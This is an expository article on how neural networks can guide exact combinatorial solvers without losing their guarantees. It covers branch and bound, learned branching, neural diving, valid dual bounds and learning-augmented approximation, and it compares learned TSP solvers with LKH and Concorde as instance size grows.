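An exact solver proves that its answer is optimal. A network can make some, but not all, of the solver's decisions without weakening that proof, and this can speed up the search. Most exact solvers for planning problems use branch and bound on integer programs, which have a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that must take whole-number values. The TSP, MIS and many scheduling problems can take this form.

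### Branch and bound on three items

A small knapsack problem shows the method. A bag has room for 50 units. Item A is worth 60 and has size 10, B is worth 100 and has size 20, and C is worth 120 and has size 30. Each item has a variable that is 1 if the item goes into the bag and 0 if it stays out.

1. **Relax.** The solver allows fractions of items. The best fractional packing takes all of A, all of B and two thirds of C, and is worth 240.
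2. **Bound.** Every real packing was also allowed in the relaxed problem, so none is worth more than 240.
3. **Branch.** C has a fractional value, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. Without C, the best packing is A and B, worth 160. With C, the other 20 units hold A and half of B, for a total of 230.
4. **Branch again.** In the case with C, the solver now splits on B. B and C fill the bag and are worth 220. Without B, the best packing is A and C, worth 180.
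5. **Prune.** The solver has a packing worth 220. The other two cases cannot exceed 180 and 160, so it discards them, and 220 is optimal.

The five nodes of the search tree are the original problem and four cases. If the solver had stopped after step 3, it could still have reported a packing worth 160 and a proof that no packing is worth more than 230.

### What a network may decide

| Decision | Effect of a bad choice | Is the final answer still optimal? |
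|---|---|---|
| Which variable to branch on | The tree is larger | Yes |
| Which case to examine next | Good solutions and pruning come later | Yes |
| Which solution to try first | The solver rejects or later improves it | Yes |
| A bound for pruning, without proof | The solver may discard the optimum | No |
| Variables to fix for good, without proof | The solver may exclude the optimum | No |

If the solver branches on A first, the tree has seven nodes instead of five, but the answer is the same. A suggested first solution is safe because the solver can check whether it fits. It would reject a suggestion to take all three items, which have a total size of 60, and accept a suggestion to take A and C, which are worth 180.

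Now suppose a network estimates that no packing with both B and C is worth more than 175. The solver already has a packing worth 180, so it discards all packings with both B and C, including the optimal one, which is worth 220. It then reports 180 as the optimum.

Even an optimal first solution may save little work. If a network suggests B and C at the start, with a total value of 220, plain branch and bound still needs all five nodes to show that nothing is better. The bound is 240 at the first node and 230 after the solver adds C. Both exceed 220, so the solver has to branch at each of these nodes.

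### Learned branching

Strong branching is the rule that usually gives the smallest trees. Before choosing a variable, it solves the relaxed problem for both cases of each candidate and scores the candidate by multiplying the two improvements in the bound. Branching on C lowers the bound by 80 in one case and by 10 in the other, for a score of 800. Branching on A lowers it by 20 without A but not at all with A, so the score is zero. These tests take too long on large problems, so solvers usually switch to faster estimates after the first part of the search.

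Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a GNN to imitate strong branching. The GNN's input graph has one vertex for each variable and one for each constraint, with an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. For each of four problems, they trained the network on 100,000 strong-branching choices recorded on 10,000 random instances.

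The researchers put the network into SCIP, an open-source solver, and compared it with SCIP's own branching rule. One test problem was set covering, where the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element. On instances four times as large as those in training, SCIP solved 70 of 100 runs within an hour with the network and 65 with its own rule. The average time fell from 1,677 to 1,490 seconds. But on maximum independent set (MIS) instances three times the training size, SCIP solved only 29 runs with the network and 42 with its own rule.

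A newer comparison is less favourable to large networks. Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, tested the same kind of GNN in SCIP 8. They also fitted a simpler formula, a weighted sum of a variable's features and products of pairs of those features. The formula has a few hundred weights, compared with 64,000 for the GNN. The table shows results for their largest instances, with 100 runs per rule and a one-hour limit.

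| Branching rule | Set covering: solved | Time | Nodes | MIS: solved | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's own rule | 65 | 1,281 s | 89,785 | 41 | 1,173 s | 21,163 |
| GNN on a graphics processor | 63 | 1,515 s | 59,478 | 20 | 1,818 s | 42,459 |
| GNN on an ordinary processor | 19 | 3,250 s | 126,884 | 20 | 1,982 s | 42,451 |
| Simple formula | 67 | 1,205 s | 75,031 | 40 | 500 s | 10,047 |

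The averages leave out runs that no rule finished. A run that reached the time limit counts as 3,600 seconds and is usually assigned the largest node count among the solved runs, so the node counts are rough where many runs failed. SCIP's own count is also too low because it omits some of the work done during strong branching.

On set covering, the GNN on a graphics processor produced the smallest search trees but took longer than the simple formula because each of its decisions takes more time. It also imitated strong branching more accurately, making the same first choice at 62% of nodes on small instances, compared with 57% for the formula. The GNN's weakness on MIS is probably partly because it was trained only on small instances, while this version of the formula was trained on instances of the size it was tested on. On small MIS instances, the GNN took 4.2 seconds, compared with 6.4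 for SCIP.

The simple formula was faster than SCIP's rule on average for all four problems and all sizes. On large combinatorial auctions, where the task is to accept the most valuable set of bids that do not share items, it reduced the time from 137 to 103 seconds. These savings are useful, but they don't amount to a change in how the running time grows. SCIP 8 dates from 2021, and later versions may have narrowed the difference.

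### Diving for a first solution

Neural diving uses a network to find good solutions early. In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN to predict values for the variables. As *FMIP* (2025) describes the method, it fixes a chosen share of the variables at their predicted values and leaves the rest to a conventional solver. It does this several times with different choices, solves the smaller problems in parallel, and returns the best solution.

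In the knapsack example, a network might fix A in the bag. The solver would then find A and C, worth 180, and could not improve on that while A stayed fixed. Diving alone therefore has no optimality guarantee. If the solver uses A and C only as a first solution and goes on to solve the full problem, it still reaches 220.

On sets of similar instances, Nair and colleagues' method was 3 to 10 times as fast as a tuned version of SCIP at coming within an average of 1% of the best known value. They also trained a branching network. On four datasets, it left a gap 2 to 20 times smaller than SCIP's between the proved bound and the best known value.

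Recent work often uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that is generally much faster than SCIP. Predict-and-Search, a later relative of diving, lets the solver change a limited number of the predicted values. *SHSP* (2026) makes the prediction in stages instead of all at once. With Gurobi and a 1,000-second limit, this reduced the distance to the best known value by 99.7% on combinatorial auctions and by 24% to 42% on three other sets of instances. Combined with another learned search method, SHSP found better auction solutions in 1,000 seconds than Gurobi alone found in an hour. *Learning Early-to-Final Solution Consistency for MILP Acceleration* (2026) reports an average reduction of 56.9% for Predict-and-Search, and its network also worked with SCIP without retraining.

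These percentages mainly compare learned methods with one another, and they measure solution quality, not proofs of optimality. When Gurobi finishes a search near the prediction, it has proved optimality only within that neighbourhood. *ML-Guided Primal Heuristics for Mixed Binary Quadratic Programs* (2026) reports less uniform results on problems with quadratic objectives. Its best learned method found good solutions sooner than Gurobi on all four sets of instances, but Gurobi's final solutions were slightly better on one set. An older learned method found no feasible solution for some instances.

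### The worst case stays exponential

Some small-looking problems defeat every rule for choosing a variable, whether it comes from an expert, a network or code written by a language model. In an example of the kind Robert Jeroslow published in 1974, 101 variables must each be 0 or 1 and satisfy

2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₁₀₁ = 101

There is no solution, because the left side is always even. But the relaxed problem, which allows fractions, does have solutions, since the variables only have to add up to 50.5. After the solver has fixed any 50 variables, the other 51 can still make up the difference. The solver must therefore fix at least 51 variables on every branch before it can discard that branch, so the tree has at least 2⁵¹ branches, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

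A solver that can split on sums needs only three nodes here, because the sum of the variables is either at most 50 or at least 51, and neither case allows 50.5. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) cites several such examples, where splits on single variables need trees of exponential size and more general splits do not. But in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) constructed a packing problem, a set-covering problem and a TSP instance for which every tree has exponential size, even when each split can use any whole-number combination of the variables.

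Their theorem does not assume P ≠ NP, but it covers only branching and bounding. Real solvers also simplify the problem first and add constraints that cut off fractional solutions, which would solve Jeroslow's example immediately. If P ≠ NP, none of these additions makes the running time polynomial on every instance. A learned rule can also make a solver slower, as the MIS results show, so a user with a deadline may not get a proof that the solver would have finished in time with its default rule.

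### Bounds that hold for any network output

A network can supply a safe bound if it outputs the ingredients of a proof instead of the bound itself, as with OptGNN's vectors for Max-Cut. In the knapsack problem, let the network choose a price μ ≥ 0 for each unit of space. For any such price, no packing is worth more than

50μ + Σ max(0, v − μs)

where the sum runs over all items, and v and s are an item's value and size. A packing that fits uses at most 50 units, so its value is at most 50μ plus the sum of v − μs over the packed items. Replacing every negative term with zero and including the items left out can only raise the total.

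With μ = 4, the bound is 200 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 240, the same as from the relaxed problem. Setting μ = 3 gives a weaker bound of 250, and μ = 10 gives 500. The number μ is called a Lagrangian multiplier, and a solver needs one for each constraint it relaxes. Solvers normally improve these multipliers over many rounds. *Predicting Accurate Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2023) trains a network to output good multipliers at once, using the bound as the training objective.

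*Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (Bessa, Dabert and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to solvers that handle more general constraints. The method gives each constraint its own copy of the variables and uses multipliers to penalise disagreement between the copies, so the solver can handle each constraint separately. On a knapsack problem with several capacities and a shift-scheduling problem, learned multipliers reduced running time by more than half compared with improving the multipliers over the usual repeated rounds. The bound is valid for any multipliers, provided the solver finds the true optimum of each separate problem.

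In *Neural Dual Bounds*, Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) built a similar guarantee into a network for finding the most probable combination of values in a probabilistic model. They split the objective into parts and bounded each part separately. The network can shift amounts between parts, but the architecture subtracts from one part exactly what it adds to another, so the total for any combination stays the same. The sum of the parts' separate maxima is therefore an upper bound on the best total, whatever the network outputs.

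One pass takes less than 0.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and a conventional method can then tighten the bound. After ten rounds, the bound from the learned start was at least as good as the bound from the standard start in every run for 11 of 15 benchmark models. The advantage shrinks with more rounds because both bounds approach the same limit, which may still be above the optimum.

Some other methods predict the bound directly and add a safety margin based on test data. Suppose each bound is valid with probability 99% and errors are independent. If 20 nodes lie on the path to the optimum, there is an 18% chance that at least one of their bounds is invalid. Any invalid bound among them could make the solver discard the optimum.

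### Checking each proposal before using it

A solver can also let a network propose what to discard, then act only on the proposals it confirms. Li and Hai (2026) developed this approach in *CASP* for five NP-hard problems, including knapsack and vertex cover, using checks that run in polynomial time.

Suppose the solver has already found the packing worth 220, and a network proposes that C must be in the bag. The solver accepts the proposal because the relaxed problem without C is worth only 160. With C fixed, the bound without B is 180, so the solver can confirm that B must be in the bag too. The bag is then full and the problem is solved. If the network had first proposed leaving A out, the solver would have rejected the proposal even though it is correct, because the bound with A is 240. The check prevents wrong deletions, but it cannot confirm every correct proposal.

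Two proposals can each be safe alone but unsafe when applied together. If a problem has two optimal solutions, one proposal may remove an item that the first solution needs, and the other may remove an item that the second needs, so applying both eliminates both solutions. Li and Hai therefore apply such proposals one at a time and check each against the problem that remains.

In one set of experiments, acting on a trained network's proposals without checking them lost up to 26% of the optimal value when the test instances differed from the training instances. Checking the same proposals prevented any loss, but checking adds time, and poor proposals save none to offset it.

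### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers can apply the same principle to the whole search, by writing out a proof that a separate program checks. Take the formula

(x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

If the solver sets x to false, the first clause requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false. The solver records a new clause that contains only x, so x must be true. The last two clauses then require z to be both true and false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

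The proof is the list of new clauses, here x and then the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. To check a clause, the checker assumes all its literals are false and follows the forced values until two of them conflict. Modern solvers that use conflict-driven clause learning write such proofs in a standard format called DRAT, which also allows some stronger steps. Researchers have formally verified some checkers, so users don't have to trust the solver's code.

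A network can choose which variable the solver tries next without affecting the proof's validity. Cappart and colleagues describe a 2019 version that added a GNN to the solvers MiniSat, Glucose and Z3. The GNN predicted which variables were likely to appear in a contradictory part of the formula, and the solvers branched on those first. A wrong prediction makes the search and its proof longer, but a checker can verify the proof without information about why the solver chose each variable.

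In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof of about 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples. Ordinary clause learning is based on a proof system called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole, have only exponentially long resolution proofs, so no choice of variables can shorten them to polynomial length.

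### Running a classical algorithm as well

For many large instances, a proof of optimality takes too long, and an approximation ratio is the best available guarantee. A learned solver for a problem such as vertex cover or the metric TSP can have the same ratio as a classical algorithm if it also runs that algorithm and returns the better feasible solution. This doubles the computation when the two methods take about the same time. Similarly, an exact solver can alternate between two separate searches, one using a learned branching rule and the other a conventional one. It then finishes in about twice the time the faster search would take alone.

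In research on algorithms with predictions, an algorithm for a minimisation problem is c-consistent if its ratio is at most c when the predictions are perfect, and r-robust if its ratio is at most r for any predictions. It is smooth if its guarantee worsens gradually as the errors grow. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) traces the approach mainly to online problems such as caching, where a computer must decide which data to keep in fast memory before it knows what it will need. An online algorithm often has to trade consistency against robustness because it cannot follow two plans and choose between them afterwards. When the whole instance is available from the start, an algorithm can compute both solutions and keep the better one, so robustness requires only extra computing time. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*,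 list the resources needed to obtain predictions among the field's open problems.

A network that outputs a vertex cover, combined with the classical algorithm, is 1-consistent and 2-robust, but not smooth. If the network's cover is optimal except for one missing vertex, the cover leaves an edge uncovered, and the solver falls back on an answer that may be twice as large as the optimum.

### A guarantee that depends on the size of the error

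*Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Eliáš and colleagues, 2024) presents a general way to keep the correct part of such a prediction. The method applies to problems that ask for a feasible set of items with minimum total weight. It sets the weight of every predicted item to zero, then runs a classical algorithm with approximation ratio ρ. Selecting a predicted item then adds nothing to the total weight the algorithm tries to minimize, so only items outside the prediction count toward it.

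Let η⁺ be the total cost of the items the network wrongly includes and η⁻ the total cost of the optimal items it leaves out. The ratio is at most

1 + (η⁺ + (ρ − 1)η⁻)/OPT

where OPT is the optimal cost. Suppose the best vertex cover costs 100, and the network includes wrong vertices worth 5 and leaves out correct ones worth 10. The predicted vertices cost 95 in total. The missing vertices would complete the cover for 10, so a classical algorithm with ratio 2 adds vertices worth at most 20. The result costs at most 115.

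The method also works for MIS, where no useful worst-case ratio is possible on general graphs if P ≠ NP. Suppose the largest independent set has 100 vertices, and the network predicts 90 of them plus 5 wrong vertices. Removing those 5 would eliminate all edges inside the predicted set, so the classical vertex-cover algorithm removes at most 10 vertices and leaves at least 85.

For the metric TSP, setting some distances to zero can make a detour shorter than the direct route. The decoder of Eliáš and colleagues avoids this problem because its later steps use the real distances.

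Antoniadis and colleagues make no assumption about which items the network gets wrong, so an adversary could choose the errors. Their bound therefore applies to any trained network, but the errors may be so large that it is useless. A single wrong item with a very large weight makes η⁺ huge. Running the classical algorithm on the original instance as well limits the ratio to ρ. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for vertex cover or MIS can achieve a better dependence on these errors. Their proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, so it now needs only P ≠ NP.

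If the same items appear in every instance, as in a fixed road network with changing customers, the solver can make a simple prediction without a neural network by choosing every item that was in more than half of the past optimal solutions. With enough past instances from one distribution, this comes close to the lowest average error that any fixed prediction can achieve. The method requires optimal solutions to those past instances, and as with the TSP decoder, the user cannot calculate the bound for a new instance.

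### Predictions barely better than chance

Other results need far less accuracy but assume that the errors are random. *Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2024) studies predictions that put each vertex on the correct side of one fixed optimal cut with probability 1/2 + ε. For every ε > 0, its polynomial-time algorithm has an expected ratio equal to the Goemans–Williamson ratio of 0.878 plus an amount that grows roughly as ε⁴. Exceeding 0.878 without predictions is NP-hard.

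The method averages predictions over each vertex's neighbours. Suppose 55% of predictions are correct and a vertex has 10,000 neighbours, of which the optimal cut puts 6,000 on the left and 4,000 on the right. On average, the network predicts "left" for 6,000 × 0.55 + 4,000 × 0.45 = 5,100 of them. Random variation is about 50, so the surplus of 100 over an even split is usually detectable, and it suggests putting the vertex on the right. A linear program combines these estimates for all vertices.

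The estimate for a vertex is useful only if the vertex has roughly 1/ε² neighbours or more. On graphs where most vertices have fewer, Cohen-Addad and colleagues use an existing algorithm without predictions. That algorithm beats 0.878 by about 1/d² when no vertex has more than d neighbours, and setting d near 1/ε² gives the ε⁴ gain. For predictions that are correct 60% of the time, ε⁴ is only 0.0001, before constants and logarithmic factors.

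Predictions that are sometimes missing but never wrong help more. If each vertex has its correct label with probability ε and no label otherwise, the ratio is about 0.858 + 0.142(2ε − ε²). When 20% of the vertices have labels, the ratio is about 0.909.

*Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to vertex cover, set cover and MIS. In its model, every edge carries a separate weak prediction for each of its endpoints, so an algorithm can average many predictions for a vertex with many edges.

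Weak predictions can also speed up exact search. Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov (2026), in *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms*, start from the predicted set and test the sets that differ from it in fewer than about half of the n items. This takes (2 − cε²)ⁿ steps for some constant c, apart from a polynomial factor, instead of 2ⁿ. For n = 100, their bound reduces the search by only about 37% when predictions are 60% correct, but by a factor of nearly 70 when they are 80% correct. If the prediction is worse than expected, the solver has to test the remaining sets to keep the search complete, which brings the worst case back to 2ⁿ. They present the result as a way around the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted along with ETH in October, but their theorem does not depend on that hypothesis.

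### Whether trained networks make such errors

The results of Cohen-Addad and Belova assume pairwise independence, meaning that an error on one item does not change the probability of an error on any other. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition. A GNN gives similar scores to vertices with similar surroundings, so it tends to get them right or wrong together. If it puts a whole region on the wrong side of the cut, a vertex whose neighbours all lie in that region gets a misleading average, however many neighbours it has. Cohen-Addad and colleagues list correlated predictions as an open problem, along with vertices whose predictions differ widely in accuracy.

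The 51% accuracy condition is also strong. It must hold on the graph being solved, and the network's average accuracy over many graphs does not establish that. A polynomial-time network that met both conditions on every graph would give a polynomial-time algorithm for Max-Cut with a ratio above 0.878, which is impossible if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems. A network might come close to meeting the conditions on a narrow distribution, but a user would have to solve test instances exactly to find out.

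A guarantee based on the number of errors avoids the independence assumption. Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2024), in *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Approximations for Dense Instances of NP-hard Problems*, prove such a guarantee for Max-Cut on dense graphs, using predictions for only a small random sample of vertices. With high probability, the approximation ratio is at least 1 − ε − 8e/δ, where e is the share of wrong predictions in the sample, δ measures the density of the graph and ε is the chosen precision. Their method also runs the Goemans–Williamson algorithm and keeps the larger cut, so the ratio never falls below 0.878. For δ = 0.5, the predictions improve the guarantee only if fewer than about 0.8% of them are wrong.

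## Routing problems as instances grow

On random maps of 100 cities, the best learned solvers find tours almost as short as those of the best conventional programs, sometimes in less time. On maps of 10,000 cities or more, the learned solvers are clearly behind. The conventional programs are mainly Concorde, an exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, and LKH, a heuristic by Keld Helsgaun. The current version, LKH-3, also handles vehicle capacities and time windows.

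### How LKH and Concorde work

LKH starts from a complete tour and shortens it with k-opt moves. It first ranks the edges at each city by how little each would lengthen the shortest network connecting all the cities if forced into it. LKH normally keeps the five best edges per city and looks for moves that replace up to five edges of the tour with edges from this list. For 10,000 cities, the list has at most 50,000 edges, out of about 50 million. When no such move shortens the tour, LKH builds another starting tour and searches again, and it can merge the best parts of several tours.

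Concorde proves a lower bound on tour length with a linear program like the RAND team's, in which the values of the edges at each city must add up to 2. If three cities lie close together in the north and three in the south, two separate triangles satisfy these equations and are shorter than any tour. To exclude them, a further rule requires the values of the edges leaving any group of cities to add up to at least 2, because a tour must enter and leave the group. There are too many groups to list, so Concorde uses the cutting-plane method, adding only rules that the current solution breaks and then solving the program again. When progress stalls, it switches to branch and bound, where a good tour from LKH lets it discard many cases early.

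### The largest proved tours

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* presents the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which the two programs produced together. The round trip takes 178 days at the routing software's walking speeds. According to the university's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun had a tour only 0.09% longer than the optimum within an hour of receiving the distances in December 2024. A day later he merged 47 LKH tours into one that turned out to be optimal. Proving that it was optimal took until March 2025 and used about 44 years of processor time.

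This is the largest TSP instance on a road map with a proved optimal tour. The overall record is slightly larger, at 85,900 points from a chip design at Bell Laboratories. That tour was computed in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* reports that earlier records had grown quickly, from 15,112 cities in Germany in 2001 to 24,978 in Sweden in 2004. The research group's home page, the University of Waterloo's *Traveling Salesman Problem*, lists no larger proved tour, so the record has stood for twenty years.

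The number of cities does not reliably predict how long it takes to prove a tour optimal. The proof for a tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time and 557,271 cases in the search tree, while the proof for the larger Korean tour took only 2,121 cases. For the Korean tour, the researchers spent more time on each case, testing 16 ways of splitting it before choosing one. They don't know whether this strategy is better in general or they were lucky with one map.

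Much smaller instances can also be very hard. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed instances for which a solver needs many of the constraints that forbid separate loops. If it includes too few, its shortest solution is a set of loops shorter than any tour. In one family of metric instances with n cities, the number of constraints needed grows at least in proportion to 1.618^(n/2), which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ for n = 100. They also built instances in the plane on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially, even though the bound from the linear program is very close to the optimum.

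For larger maps, researchers have to settle for a good tour and a good lower bound on the length of the shortest one. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 places, and Concorde's lower bound shows that Helsgaun's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. None of the learned solvers below provides such a bound.

### Learned and conventional solvers by size

The newest learned solvers combine a network with repeated improvement. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) presents TRM4CO, a network of about 7 million weights that works repeatedly on its own output. It runs 40 copies with different random noise, keeps the best tour and repairs it with 2-opt moves. GenSCO disturbs a tour with 2-opt moves and refines it with a model related to diffusion models. DRHG removes part of a tour and rebuilds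 it, and DualOpt combines a network with LKH-3. ICAM and the older LEHD (2023) build tours city by city, and ICAM uses the distances directly in its attention layers.

The table combines three studies. The rows with a time "for the set" come from Ba and colleagues, who ran all solvers at a given size on the same random maps. The rows for 1,000 and 10,000 cities with a time "each" come from Zhang and Swoboda. The rows marked "irregular" are benchmark instances, the first two from Ba and colleagues and the last from Feng and colleagues. The Korean and World tours come from the Waterloo pages.

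| Cities | Solver | Gap | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | LKH-3 | 0 (reference) | 11 min for the set | Ordinary processor |
| 100 | GenSCO | 0.0003% | 2 min for the set | RTX 3090 and 20 processor cores |
| 100 | ICAM | 0.147% | 45 s for the set | RTX 3090 |
| 1,000 | LKH-3 | 0 (reference) | 5.7 min for the set | Ordinary processor |
| 1,000 | GenSCO | 0.033% | 6.8 min for the set | RTX 3090 and 20 processor cores |
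| 1,000 | Concorde | 0, proved | 187 s each | Ordinary processor |
| 1,000 | TRM4CO | 0.27% | 4.4 s each | RTX 4090 |
| 10,000 | LKH-3 | 0 (reference) | 49 min for the set | Ordinary processor |
| 10,000 | DRHG | 1.80% | 63 min for the set | RTX 3090 |
| 10,000 | LKH-3 | 0 (reference) | 1,980 s each | Ordinary processor |
| 10,000 | TRM4CO | 1.45% | 364 s each | RTX 4090 |
| 10,000 | DualOpt, which includes LKH-3 | 1.18% | 14 s each | RTX 4090 |
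| 10,000 to 100,000, irregular | LKH-3 | 0.05% | 10,800 s each | Ordinary processor |
| 10,000 to 100,000, irregular | DRHG | 4.46% | 3,004 s each | RTX 3090 |
| 81,998 | LKH and Concorde | 0, proved | 44 years of processor time | Many processor cores |
| 1,904,711 | LKH | At most 0.0471% | No fixed limit | Ordinary processor |
| 10,000 to 10 million, irregular | LEHD | 77% | Limit of 1 hour each | RTX A6000 |

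Several of these comparisons favour one side. Zhang and Swoboda timed the learned solvers on a new graphics processor but copied the times for Concorde and LKH-3 from earlier papers. Concorde's 187 seconds also include the time taken to prove optimality. A user who only wants a good tour would run LKH-3, which needed 5.7 minutes for Ba and colleagues' entire set of 1,000-city maps. GenSCO uses a separately trained network for each size, whereas ICAM uses one network for all sizes. On the large irregular maps, LKH-3 had more than three times as long as DRHG. On benchmark instances with fewer than 1,000 cities, DRHG took longer, averaging 770 seconds for a gap of 0.10%, while LKH-3 reached the best known tours in 8 seconds.

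The strongest results at 10,000 cities come from hybrids that run a conventional search inside their main loop. HyperNS, which uses learned edge scores to guide an LKH-style search, reached a gap of 0.93%. Zhang and Swoboda acknowledge that such hybrids achieve lower gaps with less computation than general-purpose networks like their own.

### Irregular maps make the size problem worse

Real maps are rarely uniform, so a large real instance usually differs from the training data in both size and shape. Ba and colleagues tested solvers on 228 benchmark instances with up to 100,000 points, including national maps and chip layouts. They gave LKH-3 a third of a second per city and ran each learned solver without extra repair steps. On instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, GenSCO, which was very accurate on uniform maps, had a gap of 35%, compared with 27% for always going to the nearest unvisited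 city. Part of GenSCO's decline is due to running without 2-opt repair, which it used in the uniform test.

Some learned solvers returned no usable tour for many large instances. LEHD's single pass solved only 11 of the 50 instances with 10,000 cities or more. On the other 39, it ran out of memory or time, or produced a tour more than twice as long as the best known.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in FrontierCO, their benchmark of eight optimisation problems. Every solver had one hour and one processor core per instance, and the learned ones also had a graphics processor. LEHD's reported gap on a standard set of random maps was 0.72%. In FrontierCO, its gap was 10% on instances that conventional solvers can handle and 77% on the hard set. The 77% mainly reflects LEHD's failures to finish, which Feng and colleagues count as gaps of 100%. They divide the difference in length between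 a solver's tour and the best known tour by the length of the longer one, so a completed tour with a 77% gap would be more than four times as long as the best known. On the largest map, LEHD would have to run its network 10 million times to build one tour.

Their results also show that a network can help a weak method. On the easier TSP set, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.1%. The diffusion model DIFUSCO reduced this to 4.2%, compared with 0.03% for LKH-3.

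### Why quality falls beyond the training size

Ba and colleagues' uniform maps differ in size but not in shape. Between 100 and 1,000 cities, the gaps of three networks that build tours city by city grew five- to elevenfold, from 0.35% to 2.3% for BQ, from 0.58% to 3.1% for LEHD and from 0.15% to 1.6% for ICAM. The nearest-city rule, which uses only distances, had similar gaps at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cities (24.7%, 25.0% and 23.9%), so the networks must be making worse choices on larger maps.

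One likely cause is the softmax inside the attention layers. If one relevant city scores 5 points higher than all the others, its weight before normalisation is e⁵ ≈ 148, compared with 1 for each of the rest. That city receives 60% of the attention among 100 cities but only 1.5% among 10,000, where the output is close to an average over all the cities. Its score would have to rise by another 4.6 points to restore the original share, but training on 100 cities does not teach the network to make this adjustment.

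Neighbouring cities also get closer together as instances grow. When cities are placed uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 1, the nearest neighbour is on average about 0.05 away with 100 cities and 0.005 away with 10,000. A network trained on the smaller maps rarely had to distinguish points so close together. Zhang and Swoboda's experiments with TRM4CO show that a network can be sensitive to this scale. Its gap was 5.6 times as large when it received plain coordinates instead of wave-like features matched to the distance between neighbours. Features with an even finer scale also increased the gap.

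Errors can then compound, and the percentage gap to the optimal tour grows when one mistake makes the next more likely. Skipping a city, for example, leaves an arrangement of unvisited cities that rarely occurs along good tours. A network trained on optimal tours has had few such examples to learn from, and the tour may have to come back across the map at the end. A larger number of steps also brings more mistakes, but this alone would not raise the percentage gap. If the network makes a mistake at 1% of steps, 10,000 cities bring 100 times as many mistakes as 100 cities on the same map. Each mistake adds about a tenth as much distance because neighbours are ten times closer, and the optimal tour is ten times as long, so the percentage stays the same.

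How much each cause contributes is unclear. Ba and colleagues write that researchers do not yet systematically understand how changes in the data affect these networks.

### Scaling laws

Larger instances are also harder when a network trains on exactly the size it has to solve. In *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025) trained separate networks, all the same size, on problems of 5 to 50 cities in steps of 5. The extra length of the networks' tours over the optimal ones, in map units, grew roughly as n^1.86 with reinforcement learning and n^1.69 with training on optimal tours, where n is the number of cities. The optimal length grows roughly as √n, so for reinforcement learning the percentage gap grows as about n^1.36, which means that doubling the number of cities multiplies the gap by about 2.6.

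This trend cannot continue indefinitely. The extra length of a random tour grows only in proportion to n, so the fitted curve for reinforcement learning would make the network worse than random at around 40,000 cities. Weissman and colleagues expect the curve to flatten before that point. Their exponents are also uncertain, because the largest instances influence the fit most and the networks for those instances needed the longest training. By contrast, when they added spatial dimensions, the extra length levelled off in tests with 10 or 20 cities and up to 100 dimensions.

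Larger networks and more computation improve results at a fixed instance size. On 20-city maps, the gap in length between the network's tours and optimal ones fell as a power of both the number of weights, over a range of about 60,000 to 6 million, and the computation spent on training. The best network size for a given amount of training computation grew as a power of that amount, much as it does for language models. Training on optimal tours used computation more efficiently than reinforcement learning did.

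A network's performance depends on its shape as well as its size. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* compared 12 networks, ranging from 1.3 million to 144 million weights, on 100-city maps. Doubling the number of weights by adding layers roughly halved the optimality gap, while doubling it by widening the layers reduced the gap by only 15% to 24%. A network with 42 narrow layers and 9 million weights did better than one with 12 wide layers and 41 million. The deeper networks also gained more from additional training data and from a wider beam search.

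### Keeping the network on familiar ground

Some solvers try to cope with larger maps by making the network concentrate on nearby cities. ICAM includes distances in its attention, ELG combines a network for the whole map with one for the immediate surroundings, and L2R restricts the choice at each step to a small set of candidates. L2R solved all 50 of Ba and colleagues' irregular maps with at least 10,000 cities, with an average gap of 8.5%, in about two and a half minutes each. Inserting cities in random order, each where it adds the least distance, gave a gap of 16.4% in 9 seconds. ELG solved only 6 of the 50, so focusing on nearby cities is not enough if another part of the network still has to process the whole map.

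Another response is a larger decoder, the part of the network that picks the next city. The attention model computes its city vectors once and then makes each choice with a small decoder. LEHD and BQ recompute the vectors of the remaining cities at every step, so the network can adapt to the cities still unvisited. This is part of why a single network trained on small maps still has a gap of only 2% to 3% at 1,000 cities. But comparing all remaining cities with one another at each of n steps takes about n³ operations, so ten times as many cities require about a thousand times as much work. This explains many of the failures on large maps.

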